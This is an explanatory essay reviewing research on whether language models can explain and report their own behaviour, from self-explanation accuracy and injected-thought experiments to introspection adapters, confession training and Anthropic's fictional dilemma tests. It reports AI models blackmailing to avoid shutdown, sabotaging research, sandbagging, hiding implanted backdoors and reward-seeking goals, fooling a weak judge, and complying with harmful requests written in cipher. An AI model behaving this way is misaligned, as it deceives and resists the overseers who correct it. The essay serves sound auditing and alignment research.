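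The explanations also left many errors in place. Some were unavoidable, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different occasions, which no explanation could help anyone predict. But Mayne and colleagues estimate that a perfect predictor could still have reached a gain of 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, compared with the 35 or 36 per cent they measured. The gain also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8 per cent on diabetes records and 6.0 per cent on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations were so misleading that its gain was −30.4 per cent.

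### Human readers

The predictors in that study were all language models, so it didn't test whether explanations help people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested both language models and people. They used yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and changed them in several ways, such as altering a quantity so that "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" Participants saw a "robot's" answer to the original question and had to guess its answer to the changed one, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its own answer. They were told to predict the robot's answer, not give their own.

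Explanations made the human participants more accurate, and the reasons they wrote down for their guesses support this. Explanations also helped language models in the same role, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These models could decline to guess when the information seemed insufficient, so part of the gain may come from answering more often. The size of the benefit also depended on how the researchers had changed the questions, so a figure from one set of questions is a poor guide to another.

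### When every reader draws the wrong conclusion

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. For the larger models in the table, this happened in roughly 6 to 9 per cent of cases. Mayne and colleagues don't report checking whether the same predictors would have guessed right without the explanation, so the explanation may not have caused some of these errors.

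One of their examples is still a clear failure. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, although that principle would have required going straight again. In both versions, it chose the outcome in which the men died. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same pair.

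Most of the misleading explanations aren't cases of a model concealing a bias. In the income task, unanimous errors were no more common when the two records differed in race, sex or age than when they didn't. In the breast cancer task, they were 1.83 times as common when the records differed in whether the patient had received radiotherapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use medically or economically relevant facts. A developer who checked explanations only for hidden prejudice would therefore miss most of the misleading ones.

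### Whether the explanation has to come from the model itself

An explanation could improve predictions of a model's decisions even if the model had no special knowledge of itself. For example, an explanation that a patient's blood pressure suggests heart disease teaches the reader something about heart disease that most models have also learned. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as GPT-5 or Gemma 3, that had given the same answer.

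For all five families of models, a model's own explanation helped predictors more than explanations from other families did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with its own explanations and 31.7 per cent with those from other families. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's gave more weight to low pay, a junior post, age and education. GPT-5.2 changed its answer when the employee had been there longer and had more education. All five predictors got this change right after reading GPT-5.2's explanation and wrong after reading Claude's.

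Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence of privileged access. The Gemma models add some support, because their own explanations still did slightly better even though they don't write a hidden chain of thought that could have given them an advantage. But explanations from another model gave 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was not specific to the model they were predicting. The comparison also favoured self-explanations, because the other model was explaining its own answer and had never studied the model whose behaviour the predictors had to guess. An outsider who had seen a few hundred of GPT-5.2's decisions about employees might well have noticed how much weight it gives to time in the job.

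*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar overlap between models on questions about short encyclopaedia passages. Reasoning that Llama-3-8B wrote before answering improved predictions of its own answers to further questions about the passage by 24.0 percentage points, and predictions of two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore came from what the reasoning revealed about the passage. For example, one passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine, and the reasoning noted that it mentioned no Office of Eastern Medicine. A reader of that note could expect almost any careful model to decline to say when the Eastern one was founded.

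The results differ on which kind of explanation helps prediction more. In the encyclopaedia study, an explanation written after the answer added only 3 to 4 points, compared with 18 to 24 for reasoning written before it. Hong and Roth's study with human participants found no clear difference in its tests with language models. Mayne and colleagues found that for Qwen models the short explanation was better than the chain of thought, which was more than five times as long. These differences may come from the tasks. Reasoning about a passage often works out facts that bear on the next question. For a medical record, the predictor needs to know which features counted most, and a short explanation is more likely to state them directly.

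### Predicting an answer before giving it

A model can predict what it would do, instead of explaining an answer afterwards. Binder and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned a model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical requests, and fine-tuned a second model to make the same predictions from examples of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did, which suggests that it had information about itself that was not in the examples. When they trained the first model to behave differently, its predictions changed to match.

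However, the method worked only on simple tasks, and it failed on tasks unlike those in training. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) also point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models were trained for the task, so the method can't show that models have the ability by default. It also can't distinguish introspection from simulation. A model asked for the second letter of its answer could privately work out the answer and then read off the letter, without knowing how it arrived at the answer. A person does much the same when asked what they would say if someone asked them for the capital of France.

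Simulation may be good enough for control, since a developer mainly wants the prediction to be right. But a developer with access to the model can also send it the request and read the answer. Self-prediction would be most useful when running the model is slow or dangerous, such as when an agent is about to spend hours working with real files. A model can't simulate hours of work before replying, and such long tasks are far more complex than those on which Binder and colleagues got self-prediction to work. The models that Naphade and colleagues tested often failed even to name the fifth word of an answer they hadn't yet written.

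Song and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test, asking models whether sentences were grammatical and comparing their answers with the probabilities the same models assigned to those sentences. If a model had privileged access to what it knows about language, its answers should match its own probabilities better than another model's answers do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which surveys research on introspection, reports that they did not. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that similarity between models largely explained any apparent advantage. Models trained on much the same text tend to give the same answers, so one model's answers can match another's probabilities even without privileged access to them.

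Song and colleagues also proposed that a model has privileged access to a fact about itself only if its reports are more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Singh and colleagues adopt this standard in part. Suppose a model correctly reports that it is often overconfident about law. If a short program could detect the same overconfidence by comparing the model's stated confidence with its past results, the report doesn't meet the standard. It could still be useful to a developer who had never run that program.

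### Asking about a planted thought

The researchers in all these experiments had no independent knowledge of what was happening inside the model, so they could not check its reports. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by adding a known pattern to the model's activations. To obtain a pattern for text in capital letters, for example, Lindsey recorded Claude's activations for a prompt in capitals and subtracted those for an ordinary prompt. Lindsey then added the difference to the activations in a new conversation, which is a form of steering. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" in this way and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.

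In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. The timing matters because a steered model soon starts writing about the injected concept and could then guess it from its own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models Lindsey tested, noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and only when Lindsey chose the right layer and strength.

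Lindsey sets four conditions for calling such a report introspective:

- It has to be accurate.
- It has to depend on the internal state, so that a different state would have produced a different report.
- The influence has to be internal, and must not pass through text that the model has already written.
- The model has to represent the fact that it is in that state, which takes more than being driven to say a word.

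The last condition excludes a model that begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love" only because someone has stimulated it to say that word. Lindsey acknowledges that these experiments offer only indirect evidence on this condition. Even a correct report may contain invented detail. For example, Claude described the injected thought as overly intense, but nothing in the experiment could confirm that description.

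Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on self-explanation. A researcher wrote the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When asked about it, Claude said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into Claude's earlier activations, Claude accepted the word as intended. Its account of what it had meant to say therefore depended on its earlier internal state, as a genuine report should. Claude was still wrong to accept the word, much like people who explain a choice they never made.

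### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

In Lindsey's main experiment, a report counted as a success only if the model both noticed an injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured noticing and naming separately when they repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9 per cent at any layer. Neither model reported an injection in the few dozen runs without one.

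"Apple" made up 74.8 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The rest tended to be common words for concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses might be related to it, such as "music" for "violins". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then guess what it was. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who invent reasons for what they do. On this view, the correct guesses come mostly from steering, which makes a model more likely to say the injected word whether or not it has recognised anything.

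Two further experiments support this. When the researchers wrote the concept word into the model's previous turn, correct naming improved more than detection did. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, the share of correct names fell sharply.

Even detection is less reliable than it first appears. At many layers, a Qwen model with an injected thought was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the layers where it did distinguish itself from the other model, it still said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, and the difference still needs explaining, but a developer couldn't rely on any single report.

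Singh and colleagues tested whether the models were detecting a change in their activations or just something odd about the situation. In an added condition, they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. When the only choices were an injected thought or no interference, Llama-3.1-70B often called this an injected thought too. When the correct choice, altered text, was also available, Llama did little better than chance. Gemma-3-27B mostly said nothing had happened, and neither it nor Qwen2.5-72B could reliably tell altered activations from altered text.

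Singh and colleagues also re-examined a different kind of experiment, in which researchers sort sentences into two groups according to the activations they produce in a model. The model sees some labelled examples and has to label new sentences. The sentences described good and bad behaviour, and the groups largely followed that distinction, so a model could succeed by judging the behaviour, without any knowledge of its own activations. When the team based the groups on random labels, which removed the link to meaning, accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common group.

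These experiments used open models, because nobody outside Anthropic can inject concepts into Claude. Models might also be able to learn to distinguish altered text from altered activations. Singh and colleagues argue that no behavioural test alone could establish introspection in the strong sense, because a model uses its activations for everything it does. When it judges whether a film review is favourable, it uses activations that represent the review's tone, but nobody would call that introspection. Singh and colleagues would want evidence of a separate process inside the model that monitors the process making the judgement.

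*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers some evidence of this kind. It identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports a change and where in the text it locates the change. Altering these components alters the report even though the visible text stays the same, so the reports are probably not just imitations of how people talk about their thoughts. It's less clear that the components monitor the model's thinking, because a general detector of anything unusual could have the same effect.

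### When a model reports nothing

A model may contain the relevant information even when it answers that it notices nothing. Lederman and Mahowald examined runs in which models denied an injection that had occurred, and converted the activations at intermediate layers directly into word probabilities. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in runs without an injection, but later layers suppressed the "yes".

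In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a pattern associated with pain into a model. The pattern changed the model's behaviour and remained detectable at the point where the model formed its answer. The researchers could train the model to name the state without error, but without that training, none of their ways of asking produced more reports of pain than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. An internal state can therefore influence what a model does without the model reporting it when asked.

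Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared the information inside a model with its reports at different stages of pretraining. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations while it processed one of them, and asked it which sentence that was. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the sentence from the model's activations.

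Early in pretraining, the probe identified the altered sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model did so 11.1 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. By the end, the probe reached 99.1 per cent and the model 89.6 per cent. When the researchers made the change a few layers later, however, the model's score was only 37.7 per cent. Even in untrained networks with random parameters, a probe could find the altered sentence 31.5 per cent of the time when the alteration was large. Large alterations evidently leave traces that are easy to detect, so a model's ability to locate one doesn't show that it could report something subtler, such as why it preferred one diagnosis to another.

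### Training models to read their own internals

If models don't report their internal states accurately by default, developers can try to train them to. The obvious method is to measure an internal signal, ask the model about it and fine-tune the model on the right answers. Tang and colleagues, in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), found that this can produce correct reports that depend little on the signal itself. The trained models reported a signal well under normal conditions, but when the researchers changed the signal directly, the reports mostly failed to change with it. Tang and colleagues corrected most of this by including such changes in the training. Their result suggests that developers should test a self-report by changing the signal before relying on it, since accuracy under normal conditions doesn't show whether the report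 depends on the signal.

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report internal facts that are hard to infer from the text. Many current models divide some of their layers into small networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. Geiping's questions included which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". In a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess would be right one time in 256.

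The models learned to answer most such questions, including some about how certain they had been of the next word. Questions about how the weight was divided among the chosen experts appeared impossible to learn. When tiny rounding differences decided between two nearly tied experts, a model could usually name one of the two but couldn't identify which it had used. Geiping compares the ability to the sense by which people know the position of their limbs, and distinguishes it from introspection. The ability is close to that of the robots that modelled their own bodies, because an engineer can check every report by measurement.

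The training barely affected other behaviour. The models claimed human attributes less often, but their honesty, truthfulness and faithfulness were broadly unchanged. Being able to identify which expert handled a word evidently didn't help a model explain its decisions, so developers who want better explanations will probably have to train for them directly.

### Using an explanation as a hypothesis

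A model's explanation can improve predictions of its behaviour even if it doesn't come from introspection. The explanation may help because it describes the task well, because the same tendencies shaped both the answer and the explanation, or because the model has some limited access to its own workings. A developer who only wants to know what the model will do next has to check the prediction, but doesn't have to work out which of these reasons applies.

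Checking a model's explanation is often easy. GPT-5.2's stated principle implied that the car would go straight regardless of who was in the road, and one further request showed that it wouldn't. Explanations are most useful for deciding which requests to try. Suppose a record has ten yes-or-no features. Testing every change to one or two features would take 10 + 45 = 55 requests. If only two features mattered, according to the model's explanation, three requests are enough to test changing either or both.

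Those three requests test only what the explanation mentions. They could show that both features affect the answer and still miss a third that affects it just as much. GPT-5.2's explanation didn't mention gender, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually didn't mention the hint. To find such influences, the developer also has to change things the explanation doesn't mention.

Explanations need more care when a model might benefit from giving a false one. Mayne and colleagues tested ordinary judgments, in which the models had no obvious incentive to mislead, and they leave open whether explanations would be as informative from a model trying to hide its reasons. They also warn that an average gain does not guarantee a good worst case. A bank could reasonably use a model's explanations to decide which loan applications to re-test, but an explanation alone would be a poor reason to let an agent delete files.

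## Training models to report their own faults

GPT-5.2's stated reason for not swerving explained a single decision. A developer looking for faults would often prefer a description of a habit, such as "I praise whatever the user has written", because it predicts how the model will respond to every similar request. But a habit can be harder for a model to report, because it comes from training examples that are no longer in the model's input, while the reasons for a single answer may be in the prompt.

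### Habits that models describe without help

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about money and lotteries in which the riskier option was always the right answer. The questions avoided words such as "risk" and "chance". When asked to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the model answered "bold" 54 per cent of the time and otherwise mostly "aggressive" or "reckless". A second model, trained on the same questions with the answers reversed, always said "cautious". Betley and colleagues use the term behavioural self-awareness for this ability of a model to correctly describe a habit that its training data never named, without examples of the habit in the prompt.

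The risk-seeking model also tended to describe other people, such as the user's friend Lucy, as risk-seeking, though less strongly, so some of its self-description wasn't self-knowledge. Betley and colleagues largely removed this effect by adding training questions about other named people with ordinary answers, and the improvement extended to people who weren't in the new data. They also trained models with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. These models could sometimes report that they had such a behaviour but couldn't give an example of the trigger.

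Models vary widely in how often they describe their habits. The models that Sheshadri and colleagues built for AuditBench often admitted their hidden behaviours when asked, so the researchers had to train them not to. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models of three sizes in *Introspection Adapters*, and all three described their implanted habits less than 10 per cent of the time.

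### Training one adapter on many models

Shenoy and colleagues tried to make such reports more reliable with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that a developer can attach to a model or remove without changing the rest. They first fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to give each copy a known behaviour. For example, one copy added mistakes when asked to fix spelling, and another played down fire risks. For training examples, they usually described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's answers, and fine-tuned a copy on those answers without the prompt. They removed some obvious clues, such as answers that mentioned the behaviour.

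They then wrote general questions about unusual behaviour and, for each copy, the correct answer in the first person. Call the original model M, the change that gave copy i its behaviour Δᵢ, and the adapter A. The model with both attached is M ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ A. For a question x with the correct description y, training minimises

L(A) = −average of log p(y | x), with p computed by M ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ A,

where the average covers all the copies and questions. If the model gives the correct description a probability of 0.01, that example adds 4.6 to the sum. At a probability of 0.5 it adds only 0.7. Training adjusts A and leaves M and every Δᵢ as they are. Because the questions are general and the same adapter has to work on every copy, it can't succeed by memorising one description. Its output has to depend on Δᵢ, the only thing that distinguishes one copy from another.

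A second stage of training discourages the adapter from reporting invented behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to copies they had left out of the first stage and had another model score its reports for accuracy from 1 to 10. They then trained the adapter to favour reports that scored at least 7 over ones that scored at least 2 points lower. A developer can attach the finished adapter to any other fine-tuned copy of M and ask the same general questions.

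### Results on AuditBench

AuditBench has 56 models because each of its 14 hidden behaviours appears in four versions. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways, by fine-tuning either on conversations that showed it or on invented documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess in two ways. The milder method used rewritten answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the more thorough one also penalised the original confessions.

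An auditing agent that could use the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59 per cent of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53 per cent for the next best tool and 44 per cent for the best tool that reads or alters a model's internals. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for the tool that has the model continue many generated texts. If the two sets of runs are comparable, the adapter's lead is about 1 percentage point rather than 6.

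Without an agent, the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. This shows it can find many kinds of behaviour, but a model counted even if only one of many descriptions was correct.

Larger models did much better. On new behaviours from the training categories, the rate of correct reports rose from 37.7 per cent for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 per cent for one with 14 billion. More varied training data also helped, but mainly with familiar kinds of behaviour. When Shenoy and colleagues increased the number of training categories from one to seven, the 14-billion-parameter model's score on familiar kinds of behaviour rose from 20.5 to 64.4 per cent. Its score on AuditBench rose from 1.9 to 10.0 per cent with five categories and then stopped improving.

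The adapter could still detect a fault unlike any in its training. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that refused harmful requests in plain language but complied when the request was in a cipher. A program condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses, which included the loss of refusals 57.8 per cent of the time. The reports never mentioned the cipher, so a developer would have learned that the model's refusals were faulty but not how an attacker could get round them.

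### Habits without the goal behind them

Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on a copy of the model from the hidden-objective audit, which had 52 habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of these habits with the adapter and 2 without it. It had picked up one of the 16 without direct training. But it never reported that it was trying to get high scores from reward models, which was the purpose behind all 52.

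Correcting those 16 habits one at a time would leave the other 36 in place, along with the tendency to acquire more. OpenAI's investigation of the goblins went further by connecting goblins, trolls and pigeons to one reward. A reader might have inferred the common purpose from the list of 16, but the model did not report it.

The adapter also does worse at reporting behaviours that the original model already had. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models and treated each as the original. One gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and the other wrote the expected test answers into its programs. They fine-tuned copies of each model to have other behaviours and trained an adapter to report those. The adapters reported the older behaviour in 8 and 10 per cent of answers, compared with 22 and 26 per cent when the same behaviours were added after adapter training. The lower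 rates aren't surprising, since a behaviour that every copy shares doesn't distinguish one copy from another. Neither model had reported its behaviour without an adapter, so even 8 per cent is an improvement, but these results cover only two behaviours.

This limits which faults a developer can find with the method. An adapter trained on an earlier GPT-4o might have detected the sycophancy that a later update introduced. A habit that had built up over several generations of models would be harder to find, because the model used to train the adapter would already have it.

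### False alarms

When a model has none of the behaviours used in training, the adapter often reports one of them anyway. Shenoy and colleagues say this problem is worst when they attach the adapter to the original model.

One of their tests suggests how reliable a single report is. Two models from an earlier auditing exercise had learned to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests. With the adapter attached, they reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of answers, compared with 15.8 per cent for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. If one model in ten sandbags, 1,000 answers spread evenly across the models would include 100 from sandbaggers, with 33 reports of sandbagging, and 900 from the others, with about 142. A report would therefore be correct about 19 per cent of the time. That may be enough to justify testing a model for sandbagging, but not to conclude that it sandbags.

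In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found that the adapter's success is also hard to predict. They attached it to eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and asked each 100 general questions, five times each. One model slipped French phrases into its answers when the prompt contained some French, and the adapter described this correctly at least once for every question. Another switched entirely to French after a hidden trigger. The adapter never described this, and at least 99 per cent of its answers confidently described a behaviour the model didn't have. The adapter may also have been trained on the dataset used in the successful case.

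Kutsyk and Zieliński propose a competing method that trains a separate adapter for each audited model. They compare the model's activations on its own fine-tuning data with those on neutral data, and train the adapter to keep that difference active while the model answers questions about itself. Over the eight models, their method produced at least one correct report for 66 per cent of questions, compared with 39 per cent for Shenoy and colleagues' adapter. The share of answers describing an invented behaviour fell from 59 to 29 per cent, though independent raters' labels suggest a smaller reduction. The method needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

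Models can also falsely confess to faults without an adapter. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four of the AuditBench behaviours in 17.5 to 20 per cent of relevant answers, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so at most 2.5 per cent of the time. One of the four behaviours is inventing citations, which ordinary models sometimes do, so some of these confessions may have been partly true. Still, anyone using an adapter on a Llama model should first measure how often the ordinary model makes the same confession.

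### Side effects that nobody planned

In all these experiments, researchers chose the behaviour before training. Developers more often need to know about changes they didn't intend, such as a customer-service model becoming less likely to refuse harmful requests. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, using 213 fine-tuned models published by other people. They sent each model 1,523 test requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and recorded whether fine-tuning had made it safer or riskier. Then they trained adapters to report the change, and tested the adapters on models and categories left out of training.

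The scores below average several measures of accuracy, for versions of two original models.

| Method | New models | New categories | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.8 | 26.1 | 25.6 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Introspection adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
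| Yoshida and colleagues' adapter | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

Without training, the models did worse than random guessing at describing how they had changed. The standard adapter did much better, but when both the model and the category were new, it did barely better than always giving the same answer. Yoshida and colleagues' version, which processes the original model's output and the change from fine-tuning separately, did better on new models.

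A classifier that only sorts activations into categories did about as well as the adapters, and Yoshida and colleagues accept that the scores show no clear practical advantage for adapters. An adapter can also use words to describe a change, and both adapters did far better than the untrained models on that task. Developers had to run the safety tests on many models to obtain the training labels, so the method saves work only if they have many more models to check.

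### Rewarding a model for admitting faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to report on what it has just done. After the model answers a user, it receives a system message requesting a confession. In the confession, it lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model isn't penalised for admitting that it cheated.

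In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model admitted that it hadn't met the requirement.

On average across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. From OpenAI's wording, this seems to be a share of all answers. If so, and half the answers were bad, the model would have failed to confess to 8.8 per cent of the bad ones.

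*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues for training models to confess on the grounds that an honest confession is more likely than a lie to convince a judge. If an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50 per cent chance, training will favour the trick. A denial might also fool the judge of the confession half the time, but an honest admission might convince it 90 per cent of the time because the model can point to the trick. In that case, training would favour the admission.

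OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge, which was bad at counting words, to grade both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the model learned to fool the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its failures. The experiment was small, and later training may not preserve the habit of confessing. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, a paper from September 2026, describes how models disclose failures as unstable under reinforcement learning, though it studied a controlled task and makes no claim about how common the problem is in real use.

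### When the model does not know that it erred

This argument doesn't cover a model that has made an honest mistake. If it has misread an instruction, it has no trick to admit to, and its claim that it complied may be its best guess. OpenAI found that in almost all the missed confessions, either the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. The judge is also less help here, because it has to check the whole answer to verify a claim that there are no faults, but only the named fault to verify an admission.

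Confessions are therefore most useful for shortcuts and broken rules that the model can recognise, and least useful for errors that come from its own confusion. To catch those errors, a developer needs a check that doesn't rely on the model's judgement, such as a program that counts the words.

The form of the confession also limits what it can reveal. After a newer training run, Barak and colleagues found that confessions had improved on most tests but seemed to have got worse on a sandbagging test. The model had been told that nobody would release it if it scored above 50 per cent. In most of the missed cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to stay under the limit. As with the 16 habits, the model reported what it had done but not why. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer honestly about the rules it is asked about but not mention a problem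 that nobody thought to include.

### Self-knowledge or a trained detector

A correct report may mean that the model already had the information in a usable form and training only got it to report it. Or training may have built a detector that recognises the traces left by certain kinds of fine-tuning and produces a matching description.

Shenoy and colleagues favour the first explanation because very small adapters work surprisingly well. On Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed row of numbers to the activations of a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested their method at five points during the training of the model that switched to French. At most 8 per cent of questions produced a correct report while the model responded only weakly to the trigger, and more than half did once it responded strongly. The training data was the same throughout, so the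 reports weren't just repeating it. But a detector could produce the same pattern, since the change it detects would also grow as the model learned.

Other results are easier to explain if the adapters are detectors. The classifier in Yoshida and colleagues' study did about as well as the adapters without putting anything into words. When Shenoy and colleagues' adapter is wrong, it tends to report behaviours from its own training set. The mix of models in that set also affects what it reports. Adding models with benign habits reduced its correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim to have produced introspection in the strict sense of *Looking Inward*. The adapters are probably best understood as detectors that use information and language skills the model already has.

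A developer can test a reported habit, like any other self-explanation, without knowing which of the two produced it. The distinction matters more when the model reports nothing. A detector that finds no fault has at most ruled out faults similar to those it was trained on. Kutsyk and Zieliński's results show that it can miss even a behaviour very similar to one it describes perfectly.

It also matters if the model is supposed to correct itself, as Li hoped. An adapter is attached only during an audit, and a confession comes after the answer, so neither prevents the fault. A developer could have the model confess before its answer is sent and hold back any answer with an admitted fault, but that doesn't require the model to know itself better than an outsider does. Barak and colleagues leave open whether a model reports its own faults more accurately than those in another model's answers.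 If it doesn't, developers could have a separate model report the faults and avoid relying on the one they suspect.

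## Teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour

A confession describes what a model did, and an adapter's report describes how it tends to behave. Neither is the same as knowing why the model ought to behave in a certain way. A model might explain well why a doctor shouldn't change a diagnosis to please a patient, yet fail to report that it has just done so itself. It might also correctly report that it tends to flatter people but be unable to explain what is wrong with flattery.

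Developers can teach a model reasons of this kind by putting them into its training data, without access to its activations. They hope that a model that has learned the reasons will also behave well in situations nobody tested. Controlling its behaviour in new situations would then depend partly on what the model has learned about good conduct, and less on whether its developers foresaw every kind of failure.

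### A failure outside ordinary chat

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model that handles email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In two others, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this after releasing Claude 4. The researchers started with three possible causes. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour. Training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining when it met unfamiliar settings.

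They now think the third cause is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, but in the tests the model uses software tools and acts by itself. They believe the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does. One piece of evidence for this is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

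This is a training-level explanation, but the evidence for it is less direct than OpenAI's evidence about the goblins. Some of the evidence is that remedies based on the diagnosis worked, which doesn't prove the diagnosis right. Kutasov and colleagues also argue against the first two causes by noting that misconduct declined during further reinforcement learning. But that run used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about how earlier training for other abilities had affected the model.

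### Good conduct with and without reasons

They first tried training the model on similar dilemmas. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant with a strong goal could achieve it unethically. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a judge model, the assistant had resisted acting unethically. Averaged over the three tests, the rate of misaligned choices fell only from 22 to 15 per cent, although the training scenarios closely resembled the tests.

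Next they generated responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, and deleted the instruction before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and within established rules, and leave final decisions to people. The resulting responses discussed the ethics of the choice more often, whereas earlier ones had often just ignored the temptation. Training on the new responses reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and training on a larger set reduced it to about 1 per cent.

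In the best dataset, the user rather than the assistant faces a dilemma, and asks for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to affect without human approval. The current limit is 10 per cent, because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, but attacks have become too fast for the approval process. Claude declines to name a figure and explains that the people who run the grid should decide. It suggests finding out why the earlier response failed, and automating only steps that are easy to reverse.

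| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct | about 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct with fuller ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that improved the users' messages | not given | 2% |
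| Advice, without the step that rewrote the responses | not given | 19% |

The rewriting step in the last row relies on Claude's constitution, a document of about 20,000 words that describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss it in the podcast *Scaling Laws*. After Claude drafted each piece of advice, a new copy of Claude read the draft alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the draft to fit that section more closely.

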